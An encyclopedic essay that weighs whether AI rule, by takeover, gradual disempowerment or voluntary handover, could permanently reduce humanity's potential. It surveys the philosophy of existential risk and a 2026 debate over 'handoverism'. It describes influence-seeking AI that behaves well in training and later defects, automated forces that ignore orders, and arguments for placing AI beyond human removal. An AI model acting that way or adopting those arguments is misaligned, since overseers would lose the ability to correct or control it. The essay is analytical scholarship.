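# Whether Rule by AI Could Permanently Reduce Humanity's Long-Term Potential

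## What it would mean to lose humanity's potential under AI rule

AI rule is a condition in which AI systems, not people, make the decisions that steer a society, whether or not people keep formal office. It is a different subject from AI governance, which usually means the rules that people make for AI. Since the early 2000s philosophers have asked whether a passage to AI rule could leave the future permanently worse than it would otherwise have been, even if nobody died in the process and even if the people living under such rule were content with it. At stake is humanity's long-term potential: the range, or the expected value, of the futures still open to humanity and its descendants. (An expected value is an average over possible outcomes that weights each one by its probability.)

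### Existential catastrophe

The central concept is existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Such an outcome is called an existential catastrophe. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) keeps the requirement that any loss short of extinction be both drastic and permanent. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be horrible but, in Bostrom's term, "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover.

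The 2013 paper sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. Extinction is the premature end of humanity. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the most advanced technology that could feasibly be built. In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a form that is irreparably bad. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity in a good form, but later developments permanently ruin its prospects. AI rule could end in any of these. A superintelligence with badly chosen goals might kill everyone, and a world government might halt all progress while using advanced surveillance to protect itself from revolt. But the typical worry about AI rule is a flawed realisation in which a superintelligence takes over and carries out mistaken goals, and people live on in a world with little of the value it could have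 had.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes extinction and unrecoverable collapse from unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". He sorts dystopias by who wants them. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the world they have, but the structure of society makes it almost impossible for people to coordinate their way out. In an enforced dystopia, a small group wants it and imposes it on the rest. In a desired dystopia, people want it but are mistaken, because it falls far short of what they could have achieved. A desired dystopia would be hard to detect from public approval, which could be just as high under a comfortable AI government that had deprived humanity of most of its future as under a good one.

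### What counts as humanity, and what counts as potential

"Humanity" in these definitions includes more than *Homo sapiens*. Ord, quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, includes any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, counts valuable successors among "our descendants". The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that even if AI systems without any feelings replaced humanity, the result need not be an existential catastrophe, provided that they went on to create large numbers of beings with very good lives. Humans could also survive an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, classes a future as an existential catastrophe if AI disempowers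 humanity, leaves almost nothing of value, and conserves human beings much as people conserve giant pandas.

"Potential" is harder to pin down. One reading is the value of the best future that remains possible. Greaves rejects it with the case of a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out but has a 1% chance of falling. The best future is still possible, so on this reading humanity has lost nothing, which seems wrong. Another reading is the value to expect if humanity acts as well as it can from now on. That fails too, because dictatorships are a danger precisely when people do not act as well as they can. She concludes that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value, and that an event is an existential catastrophe if

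V₀ − V_C > α × (V₀ − V_X).

Here V₀ is the expected value of the world on the evidence available before the event, V_C is its expected value if the event happens, and V_X is its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The number α stands for "a large fraction". Greaves suggests 90% but also considers 50% reasonable, and deliberately leaves the value vague because the ordinary concept is vague in the same way.

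In another of her cases, a dictatorship takes over the world and AI technology makes it permanent, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else still rationally hopes for a successful revolt. If people later discover the truth, their estimate of the future collapses on that day, even though the catastrophe happened at the takeover. To date the catastrophe correctly, V_C has to reflect what an event would cause, not what it would be evidence for. The damage can therefore be complete well before there is any sign of it.

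### Lasting losses short of catastrophe

A loss can also be permanent but moderate. Beckstead's concept of a trajectory change includes such losses, since it means a lasting shift, up or down and of any size, in how good the world is over the whole future. Preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme example. He distinguishes trajectory changes from faster development, which makes progress happen sooner. *Past and future trajectory changes* later used the term more narrowly, for improvements that are long-lasting, morally significant, not bound to happen anyway, and achieved by some means other than preventing catastrophe. Beckstead's broader sense suits AI rule better because it puts total and partial losses on one scale.

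A partial loss of future value can outweigh a reduction in extinction risk. Forethought imagines that terrorists with bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk but lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. If survival without such a government is worth 100 units, removing the risk gains 1 unit (the "existential impact" of the choice), while the lower value of the surviving civilisation loses 5 (its "trajectory impact"). The net result is a loss of 4 units, and the arithmetic would be the same for an AI government.

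Bostrom defends concentrating on catastrophe by arguing that the concept is most useful to the extent that likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. Forethought doubts that futures divide this way. The dictator of a perfectly stable world regime could produce anything from the worst society to the best, depending on what the dictator wanted. An AI ruler with settled goals could produce the same range of outcomes, so there is little reason to expect the results of AI rule to cluster at the extremes.

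### Degrees of AI rule

At the lowest degree of AI rule, AI systems give advice, which officials weigh and can ignore. At the second, people delegate decisions to AI systems, such as allocating hospital beds or setting benefit payments, within limits that people choose. People can still inspect the results, reverse them or withdraw the mandate. At the third, nobody can overrule the systems' decisions in practice. Some people may still have the legal power to do so, but they lack the knowledge, time or replacement staff to use it. At the highest degree, AI systems have sovereign authority, which means they have the final say on everything, including the terms of their own mandate.

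People are not under AI rule if they only take advice from AI or delegate decisions to it that they can take back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that delegation alone does not disempower people who retain effective decision rights, other options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. But formal titles don't reliably show how much control people have kept. A minister who signs every AI recommendation because she cannot assess any of them is only formally taking advice. Rule by a human clique that uses AI to stay in power is not AI rule either, because people still make the decisions, although much of the reasoning about permanence applies to both.

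AI rule can come about in three ways. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. In a handover, people deliberately give AI systems authority over the direction of society.

People stand to lose control on any of these routes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which does not require giving orders to machines. In this account, control has four components: the ability to set and reset goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity in that loop to cope with whatever gets in its way; and enough agreement between the goals of its parts and the goals of the whole. Control also depends on who holds it and at what level. A ruling party may have control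 where citizens do not, and a society may lose control of its train timetables while keeping control of its constitution.

For humanity as a whole, the part of control most exposed to AI rule is the ability to reset goals. An AI government might supply food, medicine and peace more reliably than any human government has. Society would then detect and correct problems better than before, but people would still have lost control at the highest level if they could no longer change the government's goals. Some writers, Chin and colleagues report, object that humanity cannot lose control because it never had it. This is partly right, since no body sets goals for the species and nobody voted for the industrial revolution. But people can change course through many separate means, including elections, strikes, migration, new laws and revolts, and AI rule could close off all of these together. People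 could also lose control without any AI system gaining it, if AI disrupted their society badly enough.

### How long is permanent?

Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world, such as its rulers or values, will very probably last for an extremely long time. The term is neutral and covers a lasting guarantee of free speech as well as a lasting tyranny.

A permanent regime lasts as long as civilisation does, so a regime can last a very long time without being permanent. One that stood for ten thousand years would outlast every state in history, but it would take up only one ten-thousandth of the lifetime of a civilisation that survived for a hundred million years. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* uses a workable standard slightly weaker than permanence, which requires an effect to last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime.

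If AI rule were "permanent unless the rulers choose otherwise", its subjects might have no way to remove the government, but the government could still step down, amend its goals or put its own future to a vote. The subjects would have lost all control, though the loss of humanity's future potential might be smaller, depending on how likely the rulers were to ever use that power. Researchers disagree about whether any regime, human or artificial, could become permanent in this sense, or in the stronger sense that even its rulers could not end it.

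### Four futures

The definitions classify some cases differently. Suppose immediate extinction has a value of 0 and the future without AI rule has a value of 100. Assume to begin with that 100 is both the highest attainable value and the expected value.

| Future | Existential catastrophe (Bostrom, Ord) | Large loss of expected value (Greaves) | Trajectory change (Beckstead) | Lock-in | Permanent disempowerment (Sienicki and Sienicki) |
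|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A century of bad AI rule, then full recovery | No | Depends on the odds of recovery at the start | No, unless it leaves a lasting mark | No | No |
| Permanent, comfortable AI rule worth 10 | Yes | Yes if α is 50%; on the line if α is 90% | Yes, downward | Yes | Yes |
| AI rule that causes a permanent fall from 100 to 60 | Probably not | No | Yes, downward | Yes | Only if people cannot regain influence |
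| Permanent AI rule that raises value above 100 | No | No | Yes, upward | Yes | Yes |

The century of misrule, like the ten-year Reich, is short, taking up only 0.01% of the history of a civilisation that lasts a million years. But the test Greaves proposes depends on the odds when the regime begins. Suppose the future would be worth 100 without the regime and nothing if the regime never fell. If the regime had a 1% chance of falling when it began, its arrival cut the expected value of the future from 100 to 1. Its arrival was therefore an existential catastrophe, even if it later fell. Greaves calls the unlikely escape an existential eucatastrophe, an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. A short disaster could also pass her test if it caused more suffering than all later lives could outweigh. She notes that also requiring permanence would exclude such a case.

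The comfortable regime worth 10 counts as a flawed realisation if its technology matures and as permanent stagnation if it does not. In Ord's scheme it is probably a desired dystopia. If the rulers have a probability q of soon choosing to step aside and restoring the full 100, the expected value under the regime is 10 + 90q. The expected loss is then more than half of the full value only if q is below about 44%.

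Neither Bostrom nor Ord attaches a number to his definition, so it is debatable whether the fall to 60 counts as an existential catastrophe. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* proposes to reserve the term for the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential, which would exclude a loss of 40%. Such a loss would still be serious, since in expected value it equals a 40% risk of immediate extinction.

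All these verdicts depend on the baseline, so an estimate of the loss from AI rule means little unless the alternative is specified. Suppose that war and other dangers reduce the expected value of the future without AI rule to 15, while the best attainable future is still worth 100. Comfortable AI rule worth 10 would then lower expected value by a third, which is too little to count as a catastrophe by Greaves's test, though it would still forgo nine tenths of the value of the best attainable future. AI rule permanently worth 60 would be four times as valuable as the expected future without it.

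The definitions disagree most about permanent AI rule that improves the future. Such rule is a lock-in, and it would count as an existential eucatastrophe if it roughly doubled expected value. Yet Sienicki and Sienicki list permanent human disempowerment as an extreme endpoint alongside extinction and irreversible collapse, and they accept that it could happen even if humans survive and prosper materially. People would have lost their influence over civilisation's course and any realistic way to regain it. Philosophers dispute how much of a future's value lies in people governing themselves, and therefore whether this loss would make the future worse than its prosperity suggests.

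## Whether rule by a well-meaning AI would itself be a loss

Suppose a well-meaning AI governed well and could never be removed, and its subjects were healthy, safe and free to live much as they liked. Whether humanity would have lost anything depends on what "potential" means and how much self-government matters. The evidence on both points is philosophical: definitions, thought experiments and arguments about what is valuable. It can show which assumptions lead to which conclusions, but not how likely such a government is.

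### Open options and expected value

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord used a dictatorship with a slight chance of falling, much like Greaves's later example, to show that Bostrom's definition leaves "potential" unclear. They proposed instead that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of most expected value, an idea that Greaves later refined. In *The Precipice*, Ord returned to options and described humanity's potential as the set of all possible futures that remain open to it. He left the question of how such a set translates into an amount of potential to later work.

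The same event can be a loss on one of the two readings and a gain on the other. Suppose that under human rule the future has a 30% chance of being worth 100 and a 70% chance of being worth 10, for an expected value of 37. Suppose also that a benevolent AI ruler that nobody could remove would make the future worth 60 for certain. Installing it would be a loss of options, because the highest attainable value would fall from 100 to 60, but it would raise expected value by 23.

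Taken strictly, the option reading implies that no irreversible step could ever count as a gain. Any future that can follow a handover was already open beforehand, since people could reach it by making the handover. The same is true of any irreversible step, so such steps can only remove possible futures. Even a permanent end to slavery would be a loss of potential, because it rules out every future that contains slavery. Defenders of the option reading can answer that only worthwhile options count, but then they need to weigh options by their quality and by how likely people are to take them, and the result starts to resemble expected value.

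An option also has to be open to someone who can choose it. An AI ruler might be able to bring about every future that people could once have chosen, including the one worth 100. The set of possible futures would then be as large as before, and the only change would be that the AI chooses among them instead of people. Someone who still regards this as a loss cares about human choice rather than the number of open futures.

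Expected value captures part of the appeal of keeping options open. Suppose the future is worth 60 under a benevolent AI, 37 without a handover, and nothing if people hand power to an AI that isn't benevolent. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is benevolent. An immediate handover then raises expected value only if 60*p* is more than 37, which means *p* must be above about 62%. At a probability of 70%, an immediate handover is worth 42. If people could wait until they knew whether the AI was benevolent, and hand over power only if it was, their prospects would be worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 37, or about 53. The difference of about 11 is the option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Waiting is the better policy as long as the delay itself reduces expected value by less than that.

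None of this gives self-government any worth apart from its results. A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves, would agree with that, but the expected-value definition doesn't require hedonism. If self-government were itself worth more than 23 units on the same scale, even the certain and benevolent AI ruler in the example would make the future worse. Under the expected-value reading, a well-meaning AI ruler could therefore be a gain, but would not necessarily be one.

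### What AI power takes from people

AI systems could gain power without people losing it, as the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. The paper distinguishes "power over" someone, the ability to get them to do what they would otherwise not do, from "power to", the capacity to do a broad range of things. A researcher who cures cancer and grows rich gains power to, and so do the patients. According to the standard argument, known as instrumental convergence, AI systems will seek power because money, technology and similar means help with almost any goal. This argument is about power to, so it does not by itself show that people would end up with less power.

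Bales distinguishes three ways people could be worse off. Domination means that somebody has illegitimate power over them. Incapacitation means that they lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, with food, shelter, friendships and meaningful things to do. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Power over people does not always disempower them. A good basketball coach, for example, decides how the team trains and who plays where, but with the players' consent and for their benefit.

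Bales then asks when powerful AI systems that do not care about human flourishing would cause each of these. Such systems might want power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. But very weak systems could not get that power, and very strong ones would have little use for human labour and little to fear from human resistance. The danger comes from systems between the two, in what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, and he allows that this zone may not exist. Force may also be a poor strategy. Nations often do better by trading with their neighbours than by invading them, and if several AI systems were competing, people could ally with some against others.

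Much also depends on the scope of the systems' goals. A system whose goal is to give advice on one stock trade within the next minute has no reason to take charge of civilisation. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, by any method and with no time limit, has a reason to control a great deal and to treat even slight human interference as a threat. AI systems that have "power to" but not "power over" people could also harm them indirectly, by taking scarce land and materials or by making the world less suitable for people. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI systems, and in 2024 he judged the case for expecting them speculative.

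Bales's distinctions also apply to an AI ruler that cares about people. It would not incapacitate them, and might give them far more power to live well than they have ever had. But it would disenfranchise them, because they would no longer make the large decisions. Whether it would dominate them depends on what makes power legitimate. On one view that Bales discusses, power over people is not domination if its holder uses it for their benefit, so a benevolent ruler would not dominate them. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that an unchecked ability to interfere in someone's life is domination even if it is never used. A slave, for example, is at the master's mercy even when the master is kind. On Pettit's view, an AI ruler that nobody can check would dominate its subjects however gently it treated them.

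Bales mentions that AI systems might set up institutions that limit their own power. But Pettit's worry would remain if the systems could also abolish those institutions. Bales mostly leaves aside whether disempowerment is bad, though he notes that it can matter who loses power, since a cruel dictator's loss of control is not the same as the loss of democratic control. His analysis therefore identifies what people would lose under a well-meaning AI without settling how much that loss should count.

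### The case for handing over

In the autumn of 2026 this question became a public dispute about "handoverism", the view that people should entrust the direction of their future to AI. The best-known defence of this view is *Against Against Handover* (2026) by the blogger Scott Alexander. He sees the state largely as a provider of services, which people may automate like any others. On this account, attachment to human officials looks sentimental if AI can run courts, hospitals and defence better than they can.

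Alexander sketches five forms of handover and calls the fifth "God". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also lists five visions: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and, again last, God. The names suggest very different amounts of control. "Kemalist" recalls the followers of Kemal Atatürk in the Turkish army, who more than once removed elected governments that they thought had betrayed his principles. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state only protects people from force, theft and fraud. If these names carry their ordinary meanings, an AI in either role would leave most decisions to people. But if nobody could dismiss it, it would also have final authority over the limits of its own role.

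In the fifth form, the ruler has authority over everything. Alexander imagines a godlike AI that people have satisfied themselves is fully aligned, meaning it has the right goals, and writes, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". The biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes this passage in *Handing over humanity* and reads him as favouring the fifth form.

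This conditional claim is hard to fault on the expected-value reading. An AI much wiser than people and entirely benevolent would, almost by definition, choose better futures than they would. It would also know how much people care about governing themselves, and could leave many decisions to them. The weak point is the word "satisfied", because people would have to estimate the chance that a system much cleverer than they are is benevolent. In the earlier example, the case for an immediate handover fails once that chance drops to about 62%. Teslo doubts that people could ever establish such a system's benevolence.

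Another weakness of the comparison with services is that a state also decides which services there should be, who pays for them and whose interests count when interests conflict. Patients can judge a hospital by whether it heals people, but there is no similar test of a government's purposes because people disagree about what those should be. The argument is therefore strong for automating the delivery of benefits but much weaker for automating the decision about who deserves them.

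Even good service might do harm over time. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), Thomas A. Smith, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues that it is often rational to defer to AI advice that is reliably better than one's own judgement. But deferring throughout a career, in institutions that demand reasons only from people who depart from a recommendation, may wear away the abilities on which meaningful human control depends, even if each decision to defer is sound. If Smith is right, people who automate the state one service at a time could lose the ability to take back control without ever having chosen to give it up. However, this is a claim about psychology and institutions, and conceptual argument can only show that it is plausible.

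### Consent, conflict and human agency

Teslo's main objection is that a handover, even to an AI that made no mistakes, would leave people comfortably maintained but no longer able to decide their civilisation's direction. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean under such a regime, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also asks how people would remain useful to one another.

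The demand for consent needs some refinement, because no existing state has the actual consent of everyone it governs, and nobody asked most people whether they wanted advanced AI. Democracies substitute for unanimous consent by letting voters replace a government they dislike. An AI ruler that nobody can remove would take that substitute away. Even a worldwide referendum in favour of the handover would not fully solve the problem, because the AI would go on to govern generations that had no vote. Teslo's objection is therefore much stronger against an irrevocable handover than against one that each generation could renew or end.

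*Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, by the writer Jack Despain Zhou (2026), argues that there is no single human will for an AI to serve, because every person and every group is a coalition of competing wills. An influential proposal from AI safety research, coherent extrapolated volition, would have an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Zhou argues that no such volition exists. He says any final settlement would favour some wills over others, so "a permanent peace means permanent losers", and the losers would be right to reject it.

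Ordinary politics also produces losers, but they have reason to accept defeat partly because they can win next time. An irremovable ruler would take that reason away. Zhou's argument is strongest against a ruler that decides everything. A ruler that only prevented violence would also permanently disappoint some people, such as would-be conquerors, but few would call that a loss. His further claim that nobody could trust any single authority over so many conflicting wills is weaker. It would follow only if every such authority had to impose one way of life, but a benevolent ruler could let communities live differently.

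Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, objects above all to fatalism. His views in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from a lecture at Harvard, are his own and not necessarily the company's. The consensus is the AI industry's assumption that machines will replace people as the force that drives society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told his audience that people in the industry share this assumption because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they all think it is good. He rejects what he calls "the forfeiture of human primacy" and wants people to use AI to enlarge their own abilities.

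Ball argues that those who hold the consensus have overestimated the speed of change. If they had been told five or ten years ago what today's systems can do, he says, they would have predicted much more unemployment and disempowerment than there is now. That counts against a forecast of rapid displacement, but a slow loss of influence can be as complete as a fast one, and the speed of displacement doesn't affect whether it would be bad. Ball's defence of human agency is partly a moral commitment and partly an economic prediction. He concedes that he may be wrong, and that many basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies begin to outcompete human ones.

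Many people who accept a handover do so reluctantly. Teslo describes an employee of a large AI company who did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI but saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and thought it much better than everyone dying. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligent AI at all, is worse or too unstable to last. He thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that a handover is deeply unwanted but have nothing better to offer.

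This claim is about the baseline, which is human rule alongside superintelligence. If its expected value really were 5 and not 37, a moderately trustworthy AI ruler would be an improvement, even for someone who gave self-government considerable weight. A person can accept that comparison and still hold that humanity would have lost enormously compared with a future in which it kept both its safety and its independence. The comparison also doesn't support a handover if people can still choose not to build the systems that would make one necessary.

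### Anthropic and the line between tasks and government

The dispute soon centred on Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by the news outlet Axios on 25 November, Madison Mills (2026) reported that some of the company's employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. A company spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued publicly for human control, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

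Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei. In February 2026, Amodei said that society would want AI to take over decisions that lives and safety depend on. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people, perhaps on the basis of human values. An old company slide revealed in litigation described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

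Amodei responded the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes handing government to AI, but thinks that automating particular tasks, such as driving or designing a cancer drug, is clearly desirable in many cases. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human agency without doing anything different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

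The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that the denial did not address Amodei's previous remarks. Connor Williams, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. He dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it had full company approval. He also thinks "top AI executives" in the Axios report is largely code for a line from OpenAI, a competitor.

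The reporting is fair evidence that some people at Anthropic expect or favour a handover, but it is weak evidence of how many do, and it does not establish company policy. The remark about life-and-death decisions fits Amodei's distinction between tasks and government, since a hospital can delegate a diagnosis to AI and later stop doing so. His hypothetical economy fits less easily, because deciding who receives what is one of the main things governments do. AI systems with final authority over those decisions would be steering society even if parliaments continued to meet. The distinction is sound, but somebody has to say which side of it such cases fall on and who could reverse the decision.

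### AI successors

Some writers would accept AI replacing humanity, not just ruling it. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues carefully for this in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He claims that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires fairly little sacrifice. He adds that people may soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever mental traits they choose, and that these creatures could have far better lives than humans. He concludes that people should arrange for humanity to die out and leave the planet's resources to them.

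Other versions appeal to destiny. Teslo cites Ginevra Lily Davis's essay *The Silicon Man*, which describes humans as a "bootloader" for their successors, like the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the operating system. She adds that Elon Musk has called the spread of superintelligence to the stars a great success for a biological bootloader. But even if humans do give rise to superintelligence, that does not show that doing so is their purpose. Shiller's argument is stronger because it rests on how good the successors' lives would be.

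The argument is also fragile for the same reason. If the successors had no experiences, the universe might contain a great deal of activity but nothing of value, unless they went on to create beings with good lives, as in the case Greaves describes. No agreed test can tell whether an AI system has experiences, and once people were gone, there might be nobody left to notice the mistake. The argument also assumes that humans and artificial creatures compete for the same resources, so that humans must leave to make room. If the two could share a large universe, humanity could survive and leave the successors almost as well off.

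Critics also deny that people must judge the matter impartially. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined benevolent, far-sighted aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without humans. He thought that anyone wondering whether to help them would face the question "Which side are you on?" and could reasonably side with humanity. Zhou likewise thinks humans are right to put people first, as parents put their own children first. Impartial moralists reply that people have used group loyalty to excuse much cruelty to outsiders. That is a good reason not to mistreat artificial minds, but it does not oblige people to make way for them.

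Successor views also complicate the charge that AI rule ends self-government. If AI systems are humanity's descendants, as the broader definitions of humanity allow, then humanity would still be governing itself under AI rule. But broadening the definition gives the human subjects no more say. They have still lost self-government if it matters because of what it does for the people who take part in it, though perhaps nothing has been lost if what matters is that some worthy line of agents continues to shape the future.

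### A small error of value

A well-meaning ruler can still be wrong about what is good. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), from Forethought, argues that even small mistakes of this kind could forfeit most of the value that is attainable. A eutopia is a future close to the best one possible. A world of peace, freedom and plenty could lose most of its value through a single moral flaw, even though most people would expect it to qualify as a eutopia. It might, for example, mistreat digital minds that vastly outnumbered people, or leave nearly all the resources of space unused when they could have supported good lives.

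Part of the argument is that the value of a future may behave more like a product than a sum. Suppose it depends on five questions, such as which beings count morally, what makes a life go well, how many lives there should be, how to divide resources and how to prevent great harms. A ruler who gets each one 80% right achieves 80% of the best future if the scores add up, but only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, if they multiply. With multiplication, getting ten questions each 90% right achieves about 35%, and getting nine perfectly right but scoring 5% on the tenth achieves only 5%.

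On many moral views, twice as many good lives are twice as good, without limit. The value of the far future then depends on whether most resources go to the uses that produce the most value, which may be far better than the second-best uses. If so, a ruler who chose a merely pleasant use would waste most of the possible value. Other views set an upper limit on how good a future can be, and an ordinary happy world might come close to it. Forethought replies that the limit can still be hard to approach on these views, for example if a small proportion of very bad lives weighs heavily against the good ones.

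The danger of a well-meaning AI ruler is that it would preserve its mistakes. A government that is 80% right may improve if it can learn, but it will stay 80% right if its goals are fixed. Possibly nobody would notice, because the losses might fall on beings who never existed or whose interests the regime ignored, and the regime would have shaped the values of anyone who judged it.

The argument supports the capacity to discover and correct mistakes about values, under human or AI rule. A ruler that kept its goals open to revision, and listened to its subjects while revising them, would be much less worrying than one that had merely started with good intentions. The argument does not favour human rule as such. People have been confidently wrong about slavery and much else, and if the target is narrow, they will probably miss it too. An AI that reasoned better about ethics might have a better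 chance of hitting it.

The argument also depends on measuring a future against the best conceivable one. A future worth 33% of that best could be far better than any society that has ever existed, and most people would not think of its inhabitants as victims of a catastrophe. Readers who find it strange to call such a world a tragic failure have reason to question the choice of that standard.

### Who decides what potential is

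In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that much of the study of existential risk rests on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism (the use of technology to go beyond human biological limits), total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare) and a strong priority for the far future. Few people hold these beliefs together, and those who do are wealthier and more powerful than most. Cremer and Kemp consider it undemocratic for such a group to define everyone else's potential. They want the field to draw on a wider range of moral outlooks and to submit its judgements to democratic deliberation.

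The definition of humanity's potential can bias judgments about what counts as a loss. Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation would include a contented society that lived with modest technology for as long as the Earth remained habitable, although many people would think it had done very well. Measuring potential in total welfare can create the opposite bias, because the loss of self-government under a benevolent AI would then not count in itself.

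Defenders of the concept can reply that expected-value definitions do not say what is valuable, so a Kantian or a Buddhist can use Greaves's formula with their own account of a good future. Ord also appeals to several moral traditions, including ones that stress duties to past generations, and does not rest his case on utilitarianism. A view is also not false just because few people hold it. Majorities have approved of slavery, and Ord's idea of a desired dystopia depends on the possibility that a whole society could be mistaken about its own future.

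These replies answer only part of the objection. The formula is neutral about what has value, but it assumes that value comes in amounts that people can add together and trade off. Someone who believes that people have a right to govern themselves may deny that any amount of health or pleasure could compensate for violating it. They could not assign the right a number in the calculation, such as 23 units, without giving up that belief. The fact that majorities err shows only that a vote cannot settle what is true. It does not show that a small group is more reliable, or who should have the authority to act when people disagree.

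Cremer and Kemp's objection applies especially to a handover. The developers who decided that an AI was "fully aligned" would be choosing for everyone which ideals it should be aligned with, and if the handover were irrevocable, their choice would bind people for as long as the regime lasted. Keeping the decision open would let more people take part in it, including those not yet born. But the delay would harm anyone whom a good AI government could have saved from war or disease in the meantime, and most of those people would have no more say in the delay than in the handover.

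## Arguments about how governing power could pass to AI

People could hand power to AI deliberately, but they could also lose it without anyone choosing that outcome. Managers, officials and consumers might each have good reasons to rely on AI a little more, and together their choices might produce a society whose direction nobody can change. Other writers expect AI systems, or a few people who control them, to seize power. All these forecasts rest on causal theories about how one change would lead to the next. Such theories can show that an outcome is possible and what it would require, but judging how probable it is takes evidence for each step.

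### Christiano's two failures

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is an influential early account. In the failure it calls "going out with a whimper", AI becomes very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure and improves much less at pursuing the rest. For example, reported crime is easier to reduce than actual crime, so a police force that used AI to lower the reported figure might end up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. People would fix such problems for a while, but society would eventually become too complex for them to do so without more AI, which would again pursue whatever they could measure. Christiano thought that the usual picture of AI failure, in which a malicious machine takes its makers by surprise, was probably wrong.

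In the other failure, "going out with a bang", training produces some AI systems that seek influence. Such systems would score well in training, because doing so is a good way to gain influence, and they would remain useful until society depended on them. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster might then set off so many failures at once that people could not recover. Christiano also described a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

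### Why institutions serve people

In *Position*, presented at a leading machine-learning conference, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out a theory of gradual disempowerment, in which people could slowly lose power without AI systems seeking it in any coordinated way. According to the theory, economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today partly because people control them explicitly, such as through voting and consumer choice, and partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a population that mostly obeys the law. A culture also depends on its members, since one that left them unable to work or raise children would not last long.

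AI could end the dependence of the economy, culture and the state on people. Firms that replace workers with cheaper and better AI have less reason to keep people healthy, skilled or content. AI systems that write the stories, run the news feeds and provide companionship could spread ideas that harm people, because those ideas could survive without productive people to spread them. A state with AI clerks, police and soldiers could function without its citizens' cooperation. Competition would push all of them in this direction, because an organisation that kept people in every decision would be slower and more expensive than its rivals.

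Explicit control, such as voting, would weaken too, because it partly depends on the government needing its citizens. A government that cancels an election today risks strikes, unpaid taxes and mutiny. If it no longer needed human workers or soldiers, it would risk much less.

Kulveit and colleagues add that a loss of human influence in one domain could make losses in the others harder to correct. Normally, voters can regulate a harmful industry, customers can boycott it and journalists can expose the officials who protect it. But economic power influences politics and the media, and the media influence what people buy and how they vote. If AI displaced people in all these domains at once, each remedy would depend on an institution where people had also lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become effectively irreversible, and they class that outcome as an existential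 catastrophe.

### A state that lives on AI-run firms

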